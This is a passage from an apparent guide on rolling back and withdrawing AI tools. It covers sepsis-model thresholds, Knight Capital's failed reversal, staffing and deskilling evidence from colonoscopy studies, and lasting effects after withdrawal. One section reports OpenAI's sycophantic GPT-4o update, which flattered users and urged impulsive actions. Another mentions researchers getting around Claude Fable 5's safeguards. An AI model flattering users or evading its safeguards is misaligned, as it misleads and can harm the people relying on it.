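A partial rollback of Epic's sepsis model, for example, could go wrong if a hospital paired one version with the other's threshold. Both versions produce scores from 0 to 100, so nothing on the screen would look odd. But the Michigan researchers studied version 1 at a threshold of 6, whereas version 2 needed a threshold between 14 and 37, depending on the site, to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

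In a hypothetical case, a hospital runs version 2 with a threshold of 37, finds a fault, and restores version 1 but leaves the threshold at 37. In the Michigan study, version 1 flagged about 181 of every 1,000 hospitalisations at a threshold of 6, and 22 of these involved sepsis. Suppose that only 15 in every 1,000 would reach a score of 37, four of them with sepsis. The restored alert would then flag about a twelfth as many hospitalisations as it used to, and would miss 18 of the 22 sepsis cases it previously flagged.

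Staff might well mistake the drop in alerts for success. If they had complained that the faulty version alerted too often, they would expect fewer alerts after a rollback. An engineer who compared the number of alerts with version 1's old records would notice the problem on the first day. The opposite mistake, running version 2 with a threshold of 6, would probably produce so many alerts that nurses would notice within a shift.

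Other settings changed for the upgrade could also cause problems after a rollback. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so it would run without them if the hospital had disconnected that feed after the upgrade. Wong and colleagues note that Epic's rule to disregard first-hour scores without a blood count did not apply to version 1. A hospital that left this rule in its display after the rollback would hide usable scores for newly arrived patients.

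### Knight Capital's failed reversal

A case from finance shows how much damage a partial reversal can do. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its trading software was conventional code with no AI. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

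Knight's order router, the program that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges, contained an old function named Power Peg. The firm stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

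On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which had lost its counter and kept sending orders after it had bought or sold all the shares the customers wanted. Knight's staff tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading, at one point uninstalling the new code from the seven servers that had it. Orders still carried the flag, so these orders activated Power Peg on those servers too.

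In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million and agreed to pay another $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

Knight's staff restored the old code but left the new flag in use, which is the same kind of mistake as restoring an old sepsis model with a new threshold. It was reasonable to suspect the new code, since the trouble began on the day Knight started using it, but the old code had been harmless for nine years only because no orders triggered it. If the staff had disconnected the router first, they could have looked for the cause without losing money every minute. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally and that its technicians lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

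Staff also had warnings from about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, when an internal system began sending 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. After the market opened, senior staff could see large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, and Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

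A recovery test can itself cause a failure. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test, and one trading desk was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. A hospital that tests a restored alert with archived patients should make sure no archived cases remain in the live system when it reopens.

### Design features that help

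Knight's staff had to work out what belonged together during the crisis. A version registry, which lists every version of the tool that has been live, would let an organisation do this in advance. Each entry should include the dates of use, model, threshold, prompts, data mapping, display settings and test results, because the model's name alone is not enough to restore a version. The registry also helps to establish later which version produced a particular score. In Europe, suppliers have their own reason to keep one. Lee and colleagues note that updated product liability rules there may make a manufacturer strictly liable if poor documentation prevents a court from finding out how a failure happened.

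Version pinning means setting a tool to use one named version of a model until the deployer changes it. Without a pin, the tool uses whichever version the supplier currently offers. Pinning matters most when a hospital uses a language model on another company's servers. With a pin, the hospital can test the new version alongside the old one and choose when to switch. But a pin works only while the supplier keeps the old version running, and it may not cover the filters or other software the supplier places around the model.

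The off switch should be separate from the model, for example as a setting in the electronic health record. If the only switch is inside the supplier's software, staff may be unable to use it when that software fails or the network is down. *Deploy with confidence*, a Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) guide to introducing AI, recommends rollback procedures or safety switches, on-call staff and "failover" (moving to a backup when the main system fails). The guide is a checklist and doesn't explain how to build any of these. An automatic failover to an older model would need the same care as a manual rollback, since it could pair the old model with the new threshold when nobody is present to notice.

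Gradual release limits the number of people a bad update can affect. If only two wards have the new version, only those two need to be rolled back. The disadvantage, which DiMe also mentions, is that different groups may have different versions at the same time. For example, a patient with a score of 20 would trigger a warning on a ward with a threshold of 14. If the patient then moved to a ward with a threshold of 29, the warning would disappear even though the patient was no better.

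A gradual release also reveals a fault only if the early stages include the cases that cause it. Knight installed its code over several days, but the exchange's programme did not begin until 1 August, so the earlier stages could not show how the eighth server would handle the programme's orders. A hospital that tries a new alert only on weekdays could miss a fault in the weekend laboratory feed.

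### Keeping the old version running silently

Hospitals mostly use silent running to test a new version before launch, but it is also useful for a version they have just replaced. All four health systems in the 2026 study of Epic's sepsis model kept version 1 scoring patients in the background after version 2 took over the alerts.

As a result, Wong and colleagues had scores from both versions for the same patients. Comparing version 1's last year with version 2's first year would have confused the effect of changing the model with that of any change in patients or treatment. They could also compare the two versions at equal sensitivity at each site. Their data covered two months at Emory and more than 17 months in Oregon.

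None of the four systems reported a rollback, but the same silent running would have made one much easier. The hospital would know whether version 1's data feeds still worked, how many alerts it would produce at each threshold, and whether it was accurate for current patients. Otherwise, a hospital that wanted version 1 back after a year would have to find all this out during a pause.

Some of version 1's silent scores may have reflected version 2's advice, because version 2's warnings could prompt doctors to order antibiotics, which would then raise version 1's scores. The hospital also cannot tell from silent scores how nurses would respond to the old alert if it returned. Running both versions means maintaining two sets of feeds. The hospital could reasonably keep the old version running for a fixed period, perhaps six months, and extend that if the new one causes trouble.

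### OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, not a tool for a specific institutional decision, but about 500 million people used it each week, and OpenAI published two accounts of the rollback.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, early use and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep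 the service stable and avoid new problems.

Changing the prompt first was sensible because it reduced the harm during the slower repair. A deployer that does the same should make sure the emergency instructions do not stay in place by accident, because instructions written to make a flattering model less agreeable could make the earlier version needlessly blunt. Each set in the version registry should therefore include its own prompt.

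The update looked good in OpenAI's automated tests before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the favourable user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

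The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because people often like agreement, so a sycophantic model may score higher than a sound one on a test that counts approval. An agency could make the same mistake if it judged a drafting tool by how often caseworkers accepted its drafts, since a new version that agreed with what they already thought would score well.

The cause was also hard to isolate. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The later one describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main signal that had limited sycophancy. When several changes may have interacted, restoring the whole earlier version is probably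 safer than removing only the most likely cause.

Both accounts come from OpenAI, the company responsible, and neither includes figures on how many conversations the fault affected. OpenAI does admit that it communicated poorly. It had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so an organisation whose staff noticed strange answers that weekend might not have known that the model had changed. The company promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

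### Tools that act on records themselves

Some AI tools can order a test, book an appointment or change an address on their own. Hiding such a tool's output does not stop it from acting, so the organisation also has to cancel the account or digital key that lets it change records. This is much simpler if the tool has its own account. If it works through a nurse's account, cancelling that account also locks out the nurse, and nobody can tell from the log which actions were hers and which were the tool's.

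If an AI tool is doing harm, the organisation should cut off the tool's access at once and accept that some actions will stop halfway. If the problem is less urgent, the organisation can block new tasks, let the current ones finish, and then revoke access.

Whether an institution returns to an earlier version of a tool or to none, somebody has to resolve the actions the tool left unfinished. Suppose a benefits agency stops a tool that was updating the addresses of 300 claimants. The tool has finished 240 updates and not started 45. For the remaining 15, it has changed the address in the payment system but not in the system that sends letters. Staff need to complete or reverse each of those 15 by hand. They should find them by comparing the two systems, because the tool's own log may record an update as complete when the receiving system rejected it.

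Restarting the tool and repeating the whole batch may be harmless for address updates, but repeating a batch of payments could pay people twice. One safeguard is to give every action a unique reference number, so that the receiving system can reject duplicates. Restoring the entire database from a backup is rarely a good solution, because it would also erase the changes staff had made since the backup.

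Stopping a faulty system does not reverse what it has already done, as Knight's losses show. When its router stopped sending orders, the firm held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy. The $460 million loss came from these positions, which would have remained even if Knight had deleted the faulty code.

### Hidden dependencies

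A hidden dependency exists when another system uses a tool's output without the tool's owner knowing. For example, a hospital's sepsis alert might write its score into a field in the patient's record. A pharmacist creates a report that uses the field to decide which charts to review first, and a bed manager adds the same field to a forecast of intensive care demand. Neither tells the sepsis team, because they can use the score without asking. Two years later, the team retires the model without knowing that the report and the forecast depend on it.

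The effect depends on how each system handles a missing score. The best outcome is that the pharmacist's report fails with an error message, because she will then call someone. The screen might instead look normal while the report treats a blank as zero and moves the sickest patients to the bottom of the list, or while the bed forecast keeps using each patient's last score for days.

A rollback can cause a less obvious problem, because the field still fills with numbers. If the pharmacist's report lists everyone with a score above 30, returning from version 2 of Epic's model to version 1 could leave the list nearly empty. She might reasonably conclude that few patients were at risk.

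The tool's owner can look for hidden dependencies in several ways:

- Check the record system's logs to see which accounts and reports read the field. This will miss a system that reads a copy.
- Require anyone who wants to use the score for another purpose to register first, so that the owner knows whom to tell about changes.
- Switch the score off for an hour on a weekday, with staff ready to restore it, and see who calls. An hour would not reveal a report that runs once a month, and the test is suitable only where a brief gap is safe.
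- Replace the score with an explicit "tool off" code instead of a blank. Some systems will reject the code and display an error, which is better than treating the patient as healthy.

This search has to happen while the tool is working, because a supervisor who needs to stop a dangerous alert at 2 a.m. cannot wait for the search to finish.

Changes to dependencies can also break a version kept in reserve. Power Peg depended on its counter, which Knight moved for another application while nobody was using Power Peg. The damage stayed hidden for seven years. A hospital that keeps an old model for a possible rollback should retest it whenever engineers change a feed or program that the model shares with other systems. If nobody intends to use the old version again, it is safer to remove it.

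### When a supplier retires a model

Pinning a tool to an old model version offers no protection if the supplier stops running that version. The deployer then has to move to a newer version by the supplier's deadline or stop using the tool, and it may have no earlier version to return to if the new one performs poorly. Software on the deployer's own machines can sometimes keep running without the supplier's support, but nobody will fix its faults. Every organisation still using version 1 of Epic's sepsis model would face this choice if Epic ended support for it.

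The best preparation is a set of archived cases with agreed answers, which lets the deployer judge a replacement in days. Keeping prompts, thresholds and test results outside the supplier's product also helps, because the deployer can still reach them after the service ends. A deployer with the resources might test a second supplier's model every few months. Its existing settings would need adjusting for that model, for the same reason that a threshold of 37 does not suit both versions of Epic's model.

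### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Governments can force a withdrawal with almost no notice. On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, it received a US export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for all customers, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models remained available.

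According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in keeping the product available, argued that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the discovery did not justify removing the product.

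The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026) also reported the return in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer because Anthropic had not yet re-enabled access there.

When the service returned, Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice. An organisation that had pinned its tool to Fable 5 could therefore receive some answers from another model.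 It should test the restored service before resuming work and record which model produced each answer.

Few institutions could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and those that had recently switched to it could probably return to their previous model. An equally sudden order against a model that hospitals had used for two years would be much harder for them to handle. They might have no other version ready, and their staff would be out of practice at working without a model.

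### The federal order on Anthropic's products

PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported that President Trump gave the order on 27 February 2026, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about terms of use, and no agency had to show that its tool was faulty.

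Nextgov/FCW's *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology* (2026) described a six-month phase-out covering both civilian agencies and classified systems, and said replacing the tools might take several months or longer. Some agencies moved much faster. The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reported on 3 March that the health department had told its employees to use alternatives such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. FedScoop found that the Treasury, NASA, the Office of Personnel Management and the International Trade Administration had stopped or planned to stop using Anthropic's products.

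Defense One (2026) reported that the State Department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in its internal chatbot, StateChat. The new model's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than the old one's. An employee who asked about an event in early 2025 could therefore get a worse answer than before the switch, unless the chatbot had another source of recent information. The department also asked employees who had built custom assistants on Claude to move them by 6 March, a week after the president's order. That left little time to check whether instructions written for Claude would produce the same results with another model. The reports don't document any harm to a decision.

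On 26 March the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies in the case from enforcing the president's directive, after a seven-day delay. It also blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In August the same court set that designation aside. But the Pentagon had made a second designation under a different law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and prevent contractors from using it in their work for the department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the federal government as a whole.

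A court can suspend an order in a day, but suspending it does not restore the old tool. The March injunction expressly left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers by lawful means. A civilian agency that wanted to return to Claude would have had to move its prompts and settings a second time, retest them and retrain its staff, even though a later ruling could still have upheld the order. Some agencies may sensibly have kept the replacement even if they had preferred the original.

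## Doing the work without the tool

A fallback process is how an organisation makes decisions when its AI tool is off. An organisation may be wrong to assume that it has one just because its staff made the same decisions before the tool arrived. Some of those people will have left, and their successors may never have worked without the tool.

### What the process needs

The deployer should write the procedure in advance and keep it short enough for a night shift to follow. For a sepsis alert, the procedure might tell nurses to check every patient's temperature, pulse, breathing and blood pressure every four hours and to call a doctor if two of them are abnormal. It should also tell staff how to mark decisions they make without the tool, so that reviewers can find them later.

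Staff need the information the tool used, which they may never have seen in one place. Mayo Clinic's palliative care model had 126 inputs, far too many for a nurse to look up for each patient. The fallback has to rely on the few that matter most, ideally shown on a screen that works without the model. If the combined data appear only in the supplier's software, switching off that software removes the data as well as the score.

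When a ranking disappears, staff need another way to decide whom to see first. Suppose a pharmacist can review 40 of 200 charts in a shift, and 20 of the 200 patients have a serious medication problem. The software puts 16 of those 20 in the top 40. If she works alphabetically instead, she will find about four. A simple rule, such as starting with patients who have kidney disease or take more than ten drugs, might find ten. The hospital can test such a rule on old cases while the software still works. Yesterday's ranking may also be good enough for a day, but it will leave out anyone who has arrived since.

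### When the saved posts are gone

An organisation that used a tool to save staff time may no longer have enough people to work without it. In an invented example, a benefits office receives 960 claims a week, and each takes 20 minutes to review. Each reviewer has 32 hours a week for reviews, so the office needs ten reviewers. After buying a tool that halves the review time, the office cuts five posts.

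If the office has to switch the tool off for four weeks, the five remaining reviewers can handle only half the claims. The table compares this office with one that cut three posts instead of five.

| | Five reviewers left | Seven reviewers left |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a week with the tool | 960 | 1,344 |
| Claims a week without it | 480 | 672 |
| Backlog after four weeks without it | 1,920 | 1,152 |
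| Time to clear the backlog once the tool returns | Never, without extra hours | 3 weeks |

The office with five reviewers has no spare capacity even when the tool is working, so its backlog stays at 1,920 claims until somebody works overtime. If each reviewer worked eight extra hours a week, clearing it would take another eight weeks. The example also assumes that they can still review a claim in 20 minutes. If they are out of practice and take 24, they will handle only 400 claims a week.

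In a Swedish breast-screening trial, AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% compared with standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, according to Sánchez. A screening service that cut its radiologists by 44% would have only 56% of the capacity it needed to return to double reading, and it could not train new radiologists in a month.

An organisation that can't afford spare reviewers should decide in advance which work it would postpone. The benefits office might first review claims from people with no other income and extend the deadline for the rest. It might also approve small, low-risk claims after a brief check and accept that some of these approvals will be wrong.

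### The Polish colonoscopy study

Having enough staff helps little if they can no longer do the work well. Most of the clinical evidence on whether staff lose these skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Quality is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

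Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen. As part of a randomised trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the endoscopists kept doing about half their colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the software.

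| | Before AI | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Colonoscopies with an adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the AI caused this, because other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and the extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Budzyń and colleagues could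 adjust for those differences but not for ones they hadn't recorded. The reason for the colonoscopy, for example, was unknown for more than a third of patients in both periods.

The researchers could have tested this with a control group of similar centres that never introduced AI. If detection had fallen by six points there too, AI would not have been the cause.

The 25.3% detection rate with AI on also doesn't show whether the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had become less watchful. In an earlier trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth, so under either explanation it should have raised the unaided rate of 22.4% to about 27%.

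*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises critics' objections that real skill loss is hard to reconcile with the study's other results, in which neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The first objection is weak, because adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. The second is stronger, since the detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed. But these are larger or more abnormal growths, which even an inattentive doctor may notice.

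The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, of 8 and 12 points. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist, says that top performers seem to be at the greatest risk of deskilling. But a centre with unusually good results over three months has probably had some luck, so its next results will tend to be worse even if nothing changes. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

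It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or just paid less attention. Budzyń and colleagues play down the effect of time by arguing that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months. The same argument makes it hard to believe that three months of AI eroded those skills. It seems more likely that the doctors got used to seeing suspicious spots marked and searched less carefully on days without the marks. A record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel would have helped to test this, but the researchers had none. The difference matters to a hospital because a reminder and some practice might restore attention, whereas lost skill would need retraining.

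The detection rates were also low throughout. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the American target is 35%, so the results may not apply to US endoscopists. Her own unit at Stanford tried a different system for three months and did not keep it. The unit found adenomas in 40.1% of colonoscopies with the system and 41.8% without it, and a unit with similar results loses little by working without the tool.

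### Later studies with different results

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years, from 2021 to 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The analysis compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without it, matched for patients' characteristics. The colonoscopies were performed by 53 endoscopists, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

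Unaided detection did not decline. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was introduced continued to improve in the rooms without it, and the others showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not erode skill. It suggests that good endoscopists may learn from the software, but warns that the study covered a single centre and that some of the researchers had helped develop the system. The editorial is less reliable on the Polish study, since it says that detection fell most among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 in that study were highly experienced.

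Doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, so AI could have slowed their progress without causing a decline. The evidence is also weaker because the analysis left out about 75% of the 18,962 patients who had a colonoscopy at the centre.

A February 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, points out that in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI, and also found more of the larger adenomas there. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial polyps. But cancers are usually easier to see than small polyps, so it seems at least as likely that sicker patients went to the rooms without AI, despite the matching. That would make unaided detection look better than it was, though it would hide a decline only if the difference between the groups grew over time.

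A Norwegian study comes closest to an actual withdrawal. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian study used a slightly different measure, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

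| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced group did significantly better with AI. Neither group's performance differed significantly between the first and last phases, so Pedersen and colleagues report no lasting gain or loss of skill.

This is reassuring, but a study of this size could have missed a real decline. For the experienced group, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The study's measure also ignores polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would miss any loss of attention to the smallest ones. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies after the removal, and one did only 14.

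Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. If reliance on AI wears off after the tool is withdrawn, a hospital should expect the most trouble in the first days or weeks. The Norwegian study can't confirm this because it combines all the colonoscopies from the last phase.

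There is little other direct evidence of skill loss. Sánchez's review, dated October 2026, identified only the Polish study. A single author chose the review's studies, and the nine main ones don't include Okumura's or Pedersen's, so the full record is somewhat less alarming than the review implies. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports no direct evidence of skill loss among sonographers.

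### Experiments outside medicine

Experiments with simpler tasks can measure unaided performance more cleanly. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 85 people had AI help with reading-comprehension problems and 83 worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI. The group that had used it skipped more problems and solved 76% of the last three, compared with 89% for the other group. Earlier experiments in the same paper had similar results.

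The skipped problems suggest that these people had become less willing to work at a difficult question, since they could hardly have lost the ability to read in one session. This fits the idea that the Polish endoscopists' attention had slipped. The effect may fade quickly, and volunteers solving puzzles have less reason to persist than a doctor with a patient.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had never asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker ones may simply have asked more often. But the AI users were also 0.22 items a minute slower without help than they had been while it was available, whereas the others got faster. So a manager who judges a team's readiness by its results with the tool will probably be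 too optimistic.

### Lessons from record-system outages

Hospitals already plan for outages of the electronic record system. During an outage, staff typically switch to paper forms and a read-only copy of recent records, and phone urgent laboratory results to the wards. Afterwards, somebody has to enter the paper records into the system. Delays are likely because a person has to pass on results that would otherwise appear on a screen. Mistakes are also likely, since staff can match a result to the wrong patient when labels are handwritten.

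A fallback process for an AI tool can reuse much of this planning, including the forms, the standard announcement and the named person who declares the outage. Planned maintenance of the record system is a convenient time to practise the fallback, because a tool that depends on that system will usually stop working too.

A records outage takes away information but doesn't affect staffing or skills. When a hospital withdraws an AI tool, the laboratory results are still on the screen, but there may be too few people who can interpret them quickly. A records outage is also obvious, whereas staff may take the absence of sepsis alerts to mean that no patients have sepsis.

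The length of the interruption matters a great deal. In the benefits office with five reviewers, a one-day outage would leave a backlog of 96 claims, which the reviewers could clear with about three hours' overtime each once the tool was back. They could not handle a four-week withdrawal this way. An outage plan that relies on postponing routine work will fail if the tool stays off for weeks.

### Keeping the fallback usable

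Several experts recommend regular work without AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose scheduled "AI-off" practice, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without AI in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study. They argue that doctors can reasonably practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, as long as the institution preserves the skills it would need if the tool failed. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, also recommends periodic practice without AI. These recommendations are expert opinions rather than trial results.

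The colonoscopy studies come closest to testing regular unaided work, although they were designed for other purposes. After AI was introduced, the Polish endoscopists still did 47% of their diagnostic colonoscopies without it. This is far more practice than most hospitals would schedule, yet their unaided detection fell. Okumura's endoscopists also had rooms without AI, and their detection did not fall. Neither study had a comparison group that always used AI, so we can't tell whether the unaided cases protected anyone's skill. A hospital that schedules unaided cases should measure whether they work.

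Scheduled off periods also have a downside if the tool is useful. Suppose a clinic switches off its polyp-detection tool for one day a month and does 20 colonoscopies that day. If the Polish difference between AI-on and AI-off days applied there, doctors would find adenomas in about seven fewer patients a year. That may be worth it to keep the service safe during a long withdrawal, but the clinic should tell doctors about the off day in advance and ask them to inspect more slowly.

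Drills with archived cases avoid this problem because no patient depends on the answer. They can measure speed as well as accuracy. If the benefits office gave its reviewers old claims for four hours without the tool, each should finish 12 at the assumed rate of 20 minutes per claim. If they averaged nine, the office would know that its five reviewers could handle about 360 claims a week instead of 480. A drill should also include administrative steps, such as finding the forms and reaching the person who has to approve the switch. People may perform better in a drill than on an ordinary night because they know they are being watched.

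Keeping extra reviewers is the most expensive remedy and the only one that adds capacity. While the tool is running, some reviewers could work without it. In the office that kept seven, two could review 192 claims a week this way, a fifth of the total. If all seven took turns, they would stay in practice, and the office could regularly check the tool's accuracy against their independent decisions. None of the studies above tested this arrangement, so its effect on skill is a guess, though its effect on the backlog can be calculated.

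The tool's design might also help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that discourages people from handing the whole task to a language model. According to the paper, reducing this reliance may preserve learning, but making people better at unaided work than those who never had AI remains a further challenge.

Greengrass distinguishes the loss of an existing skill from "never-skilling", in which a person doesn't develop a skill because AI has done the thinking that would have built it. A refresher, such as an occasional AI-off day, can't restore a skill that a doctor never had. Trainees therefore need to learn to do the task unaided before or while they learn to use the tool, and to pass an assessment without it. Otherwise a hospital could have an up-to-date written procedure but nobody on the night shift who has ever done the work it describes.

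## Correcting decisions and records after withdrawal

Switching off a tool stops new outputs but leaves the old ones in place. If a faulty sepsis model gave a patient a score of 12 when it should have given her 45, the 12 stays in her record, and a doctor who reads it next year may conclude that she was never very ill. Nurses may keep sorting patients into the tool's "high risk" and "low risk" groups out of habit. If the hospital trains its next model on records from those months, that model may learn the old one's mistakes. Someone who lost a benefit because of a wrong score remains without it, and may also owe a debt, until an official reverses the decision.

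Johnson and colleagues found that most organisations that abandoned an algorithm already in use did not reconsider the decisions they had made with it. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody reviewed the rejected job applications or reopened the closed child-welfare investigations in the cases they studied.

### The algorithmic imprint

*The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses its title to mean the effects that remain after an organisation removes an algorithm. Its evidence comes from A-levels, the school-leaving exams that UK exam boards run in more than 160 countries and that largely decide university places. When the pandemic stopped the exams in 2020, the boards asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject, with no ties. A formula then adjusted the grades, partly to fit the school's past results. After worldwide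 protests, the boards dropped the formula and went back to the teachers' estimates.

The researchers interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh. All 33 students' grades rose or stayed the same after the boards removed the formula, but its requirements had still shaped those grades. The boards had demanded a ranking without ties because the formula needed one, and they did not ask for new estimates when they removed it. A teacher with two equally good students had to put one above the other, and might then have given them different grades to match. Every teacher said that having to rank the students had affected the grades.

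The interviews are good evidence of how an imprint forms but weak evidence of its size. They began about a year after the events, the researchers asked directly whether the ranking had made a difference, and nobody could compare the grades with ones given without it. Even so, a deployer should list what it asked staff to do to accommodate the tool, as well as what the tool produced. If nurses began recording pain in five fixed categories because the model couldn't process free text, their notes will still contain less detail after the model is withdrawn.

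### AI debris and a protocol for withdrawal

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) divides what a withdrawn system leaves behind into six kinds of "debris" and gives a question for detecting each one.

| Kind | What remains | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | General distrust of the institution | Do people still distrust it even if the tool never affected them? |
| Accountability | Repairs that nobody is responsible for | Can the institution name the person responsible today? |
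| Capability | Lost skills | Could staff do the task competently now, without the tool? |
| Data | The tool's classifications in current records | Do records still contain them? |
| Procedural | Routines that assume the tool's output | Does the workflow still expect it? |
| Equity | Harm to identifiable people | Are particular people still suffering from past decisions? |

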